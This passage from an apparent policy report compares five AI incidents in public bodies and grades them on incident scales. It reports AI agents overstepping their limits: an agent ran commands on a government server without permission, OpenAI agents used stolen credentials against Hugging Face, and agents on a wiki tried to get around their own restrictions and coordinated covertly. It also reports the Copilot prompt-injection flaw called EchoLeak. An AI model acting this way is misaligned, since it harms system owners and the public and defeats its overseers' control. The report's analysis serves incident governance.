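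| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public services |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The reporting duty in Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though it kept Article 73's own date. A public body that starts using a high-risk system shortly before December 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the system's design.

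Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has filed a report about agents that took over a German wiki, but it filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

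### Grades for the five cases

These grades are estimates, because no official grade appears to be public for any of the cases. They apply the American and British scales to every case regardless of country and treat the EU rules as if they were fully in force. GenAI.mil has had no publicly known breach, and its row describes an invented incident.

| Case | US level | UK category | Serious incident in the EU? | Missing fact that matters most |
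|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity | Outside the scale | None | Unproven | Whether anyone lost a home, wages or money |
| CISA uploads | Low | None | No | What the papers contained |
| EchoLeak | Baseline – negligible | None | No | Whether an attacker used the flaw unnoticed |
| Medicare portal | Low, possibly medium | 5, possibly 4 | No, on the known facts | Whether the agent obtained credentials that opened other systems |
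| GenAI.mil (hypothetical) | Low to high | None, or 3 if an attacker used it | Exempt | Who received the answer |

**MyCity** gave false answers, but they exposed no records and stopped no service. US federal agencies must report an incident if it may have compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a federal system. MyCity belonged to a city, for which reporting was voluntary. The federal definition of an incident also includes an "imminent threat of violation of law", which could arguably cover the chatbot's advice to landlords to break the law. Even on that reading, the case would score close to zero for lost information and damage to services.

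The EU definition fits bad advice better. A landlord who refused a tenant because of the chatbot's answer would resemble the bank in the Commission's loan example. Such refusals could count as a serious incident if they affected many tenants and EU law protected those tenants as New York's law does, but nobody has documented one.

New York would also have had to report harm caused by its own chatbot, MyCity, if the chatbot counted as high-risk. The Act treats a public body as the provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm CMS, warns that organisations that build systems on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI models may become providers, and MyCity ran on Azure AI services. However, a chatbot that explains general rules without deciding anyone's case is probably not high-risk, so the city might have had no duty to report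 even proven harm.

**The CISA uploads.** CISA's guidelines call it "improper usage" when an authorised user breaks an organisation's rules, but it is still uncertain whether the director broke any. If the papers contained bidders' prices, the information loss would be a "proprietary information breach". A grade of low seems reasonable because no report suggests that anyone misused the files, but papers describing an agency's defences could justify a higher one. The one-hour notice would have gone to CISA itself.

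The uploads do not meet the EU definition, because ChatGPT stored the files as designed. The Commission's draft also excludes incidents caused by users' wrong or unexpected use of a system.

**EchoLeak** could have exposed an agency's files, but no theft is known, so the closest American description is "unsubstantiated or inconsequential". One confirmed theft of claimants' emails would change the information loss from none to a "privacy data breach". In EU terms, Copilot malfunctions when it follows a stranger's instructions, but this malfunction caused none of the four harms. CMS also says that using Copilot for everyday drafting and summarising is not high-risk. Microsoft promoted the CMS guide and benefits from that reading, though it is plausible.

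In the Medicare portal case, an agent ran commands on a government server without permission, which is clearly an incident on the American scale. The portal held only totals, which supports a low grade, though credentials for other systems would raise it. A medium grade is also defensible because the scale counts public confidence and foreign relations, and the break-in led to a prime minister's announcement and a parliamentary inquiry. That medium grade would depend on the break-in becoming public.

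The grade on the British scale depends on whether an unintended break-in counts as a "cyber attack". Category 5 includes early signs of cyber activity against the government, while category 4 requires a considerable risk to a large organisation or to wider or local government.

The agent's behaviour counts as a malfunction in the EU, but it led to none of the four harms. Even if it had, OpenAI might have had no duty to report it, because the model was experimental and, according to CMS, the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule.

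A 15-day reporting deadline would have helped Australia only partly. OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, so a report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But Article 73 requires the provider to report to a regulator and does not itself require it to tell the website's owner.

**GenAI.mil (hypothetical).** Suppose the supply clerk's shared agent reveals to 200 colleagues which vehicles are out of action. If the list stays inside the unit, the grade would be low. If the same mistake lets an intruder with a stolen password obtain the list for a foreign military, harm to national security becomes likely and the grade could be high. The Pentagon would handle the incident under its own rules, because CISA's requirements cover civilian agencies and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

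### Who noticed, and what could be undone

The last row of the next table is a judgement about which single measure would have helped most.

| | MyCity | CISA uploads | EchoLeak | Medicare portal | GenAI.mil (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Mistaken failure | Mistaken failure by a user | Attacker-steered, known only from researchers | Rogue behaviour | Mistaken failure by a builder |
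| What it reached | No private data; false answers reached the public | Restricted contracting papers | Potentially anything in Copilot's input | Program files, settings, totals and perhaps credentials | List of broken vehicles |
| People affected | About 1,100 questions a month in summer 2025; number harmed unknown | Unknown | None known | No patient records reached | 200 colleagues could see the list |
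| Who detected it | Journalists | CISA's software | Outside researchers | OpenAI | Perhaps nobody |
| Time to detection | About six months after launch | Days or weeks; accounts conflict | Unknown | About 55 days | Unknown |
| Time from detection to disclosure | Unknown; journalists published their tests in March 2024 | About six months, through the press | About five months to a public notice | About 29 days to tell Australia, then 14 to tell the public | Unknown |
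| Reversibility | The city could correct answers, but not always their effects | Partial; copies may remain | Flaw fixed; a theft would have been permanent | Owner can repair the server and replace credentials, but not recall copied data | None once an enemy has the list |
| Most useful measure | Tests with known answers, and a rule for suspending the chatbot | Software that blocks marked files | An answer window that loads nothing from outside | No live web access for experimental agents | Inspection before an agent is widely shared |

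CISA was the only public body in the four real cases to find the problem through its own monitoring. Salahuddin and colleagues write that most public bodies cannot monitor data sent to unapproved AI tools. They also cite a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which 66% of security teams could not keep up with their alerts. Better detection software may therefore not help an office that is short of staff.

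Victims sometimes notice an intrusion first. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents and announced it a week before OpenAI took responsibility, according to the Associated Press. The agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and an attack on its data processing systems may have been easier to spot than a brief visit to an old statistics portal.

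Some failures continued after they were discovered. MyCity's errors were public for 22 months before the city closed the chatbot, while Microsoft fixed EchoLeak within about four months of learning about it. One reason is that Microsoft had a specific flaw to fix. New York could correct individual answers, but no single repair would make future answers reliable. The city could still have suspended the chatbot at any time.

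Early repairs can also destroy evidence of what went wrong, for example by overwriting logs or changing settings that investigators need. Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters a system during an investigation if the change could affect later findings about the cause. For an office with an ongoing leak, the sensible order is to cut off the assistant's access, save the logs and then change the software.

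The American scale measures recovery mainly from the organisation's point of view. Its best recoverability rating means the agency can predict how long recovery will take with its existing resources. By that standard, New York could have recovered from MyCity's errors in a day by switching the chatbot off, even though a tenant who had lost an apartment because of its advice would still have needed another home.

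### When the scales miss the harm

EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale for software flaws, yet its estimated incident grade is the lowest on the American scale. The results differ because CVSS rates what an attacker could do with a flaw, while an incident grade describes what happened or what officials think will follow from it. It would be a serious mistake to treat the 9.3 as a measure of damage, or to delay the repair because there are no known victims.

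Neither method gives MyCity a useful grade. At its summer 2025 rate, the chatbot would have received about 24,200 questions between the first news story and its closure. If 10% of the answers were wrong, as in the earlier illustration, it would have given about 2,420 wrong answers after the city knew of the problem. Neither cyber scale counts these answers, because nobody attacked the chatbot and its service kept running. The rate may have varied. Many of the wrong answers were probably harmless, but the city had little basis for assuming that they all were.

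Cyber agencies have a fair reason to leave such errors out. Their staff are good at removing intruders and restoring systems, but they cannot tell whether an answer about housing law is correct. The Commission similarly defends its narrow reading of the rights category as a way to keep regulators from receiving many reports that need no action.

A public body can fill the gap by keeping its own register of wrong advice. For each error, it could record how many people received the answer, what they might have done because of it and whether it can contact them. The benefits office could do this easily because its letters stay in the case files. A body that runs an anonymous public chatbot would have to weigh users' privacy against the ability to warn them, and could perhaps let people leave an email address for corrections.

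### Rogue incidents and ordinary errors

None of the four real cases of AI agents breaking into systems caused documented harm to an identified member of the public, though news coverage of AI in 2026 concentrated on such agents. "Documented harm" here means that someone has shown a particular loss, such as money, a home, health, private information or a working service. The Medicare break-in was the most dramatic of the four, and the government says the agent reached no personal information.

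Other incidents involving rogue AI did more tangible damage, mostly outside government. ABC Color reports that four researchers investigated DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the wiki to store results and leave links and answers for one another. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit flaws in the site. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. According to the Associated Press, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during security tests in May 2026, by guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two.

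These are real breaches, and in this comparison they outnumber the documented break-ins that ordinary errors caused. But ordinary errors caused the clearest harm to individuals. Air Canada's chatbot cost a grieving customer money, and the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot gave harmful dieting advice to people who might have had an eating disorder. Both cases come from outside government, and two are too few to establish a rate.

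The companies have also searched much harder for rogue behaviour. Anthropic found three incidents in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000, and OpenAI reviewed far more runs. Nobody is known to have asked MyCity's users whether they had acted on a false answer. A break-in leaves a record on a computer, but a shopkeeper who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad. The lack of documented victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety for MyCity than for the Medicare portal.

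The best argument for taking rogue incidents more seriously is that luck limited the damage. If the Medicare portal's weakness had been on a server with patients' claims, the agent could have exposed private medical records while looking for the same spending figure. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that agents may also become better at completing attacks.

That is a reason to prepare for worse incidents, but it does not show that rogue agents have already harmed more people than ordinary errors. The benefits office's priorities depend on what its assistant can do. While it only drafts letters, wrong advice and leaks deserve most of the office's attention. If the office let it complete cases, unauthorised actions would become at least as urgent, because a mistaken payment or refusal could take effect before anyone checked it.
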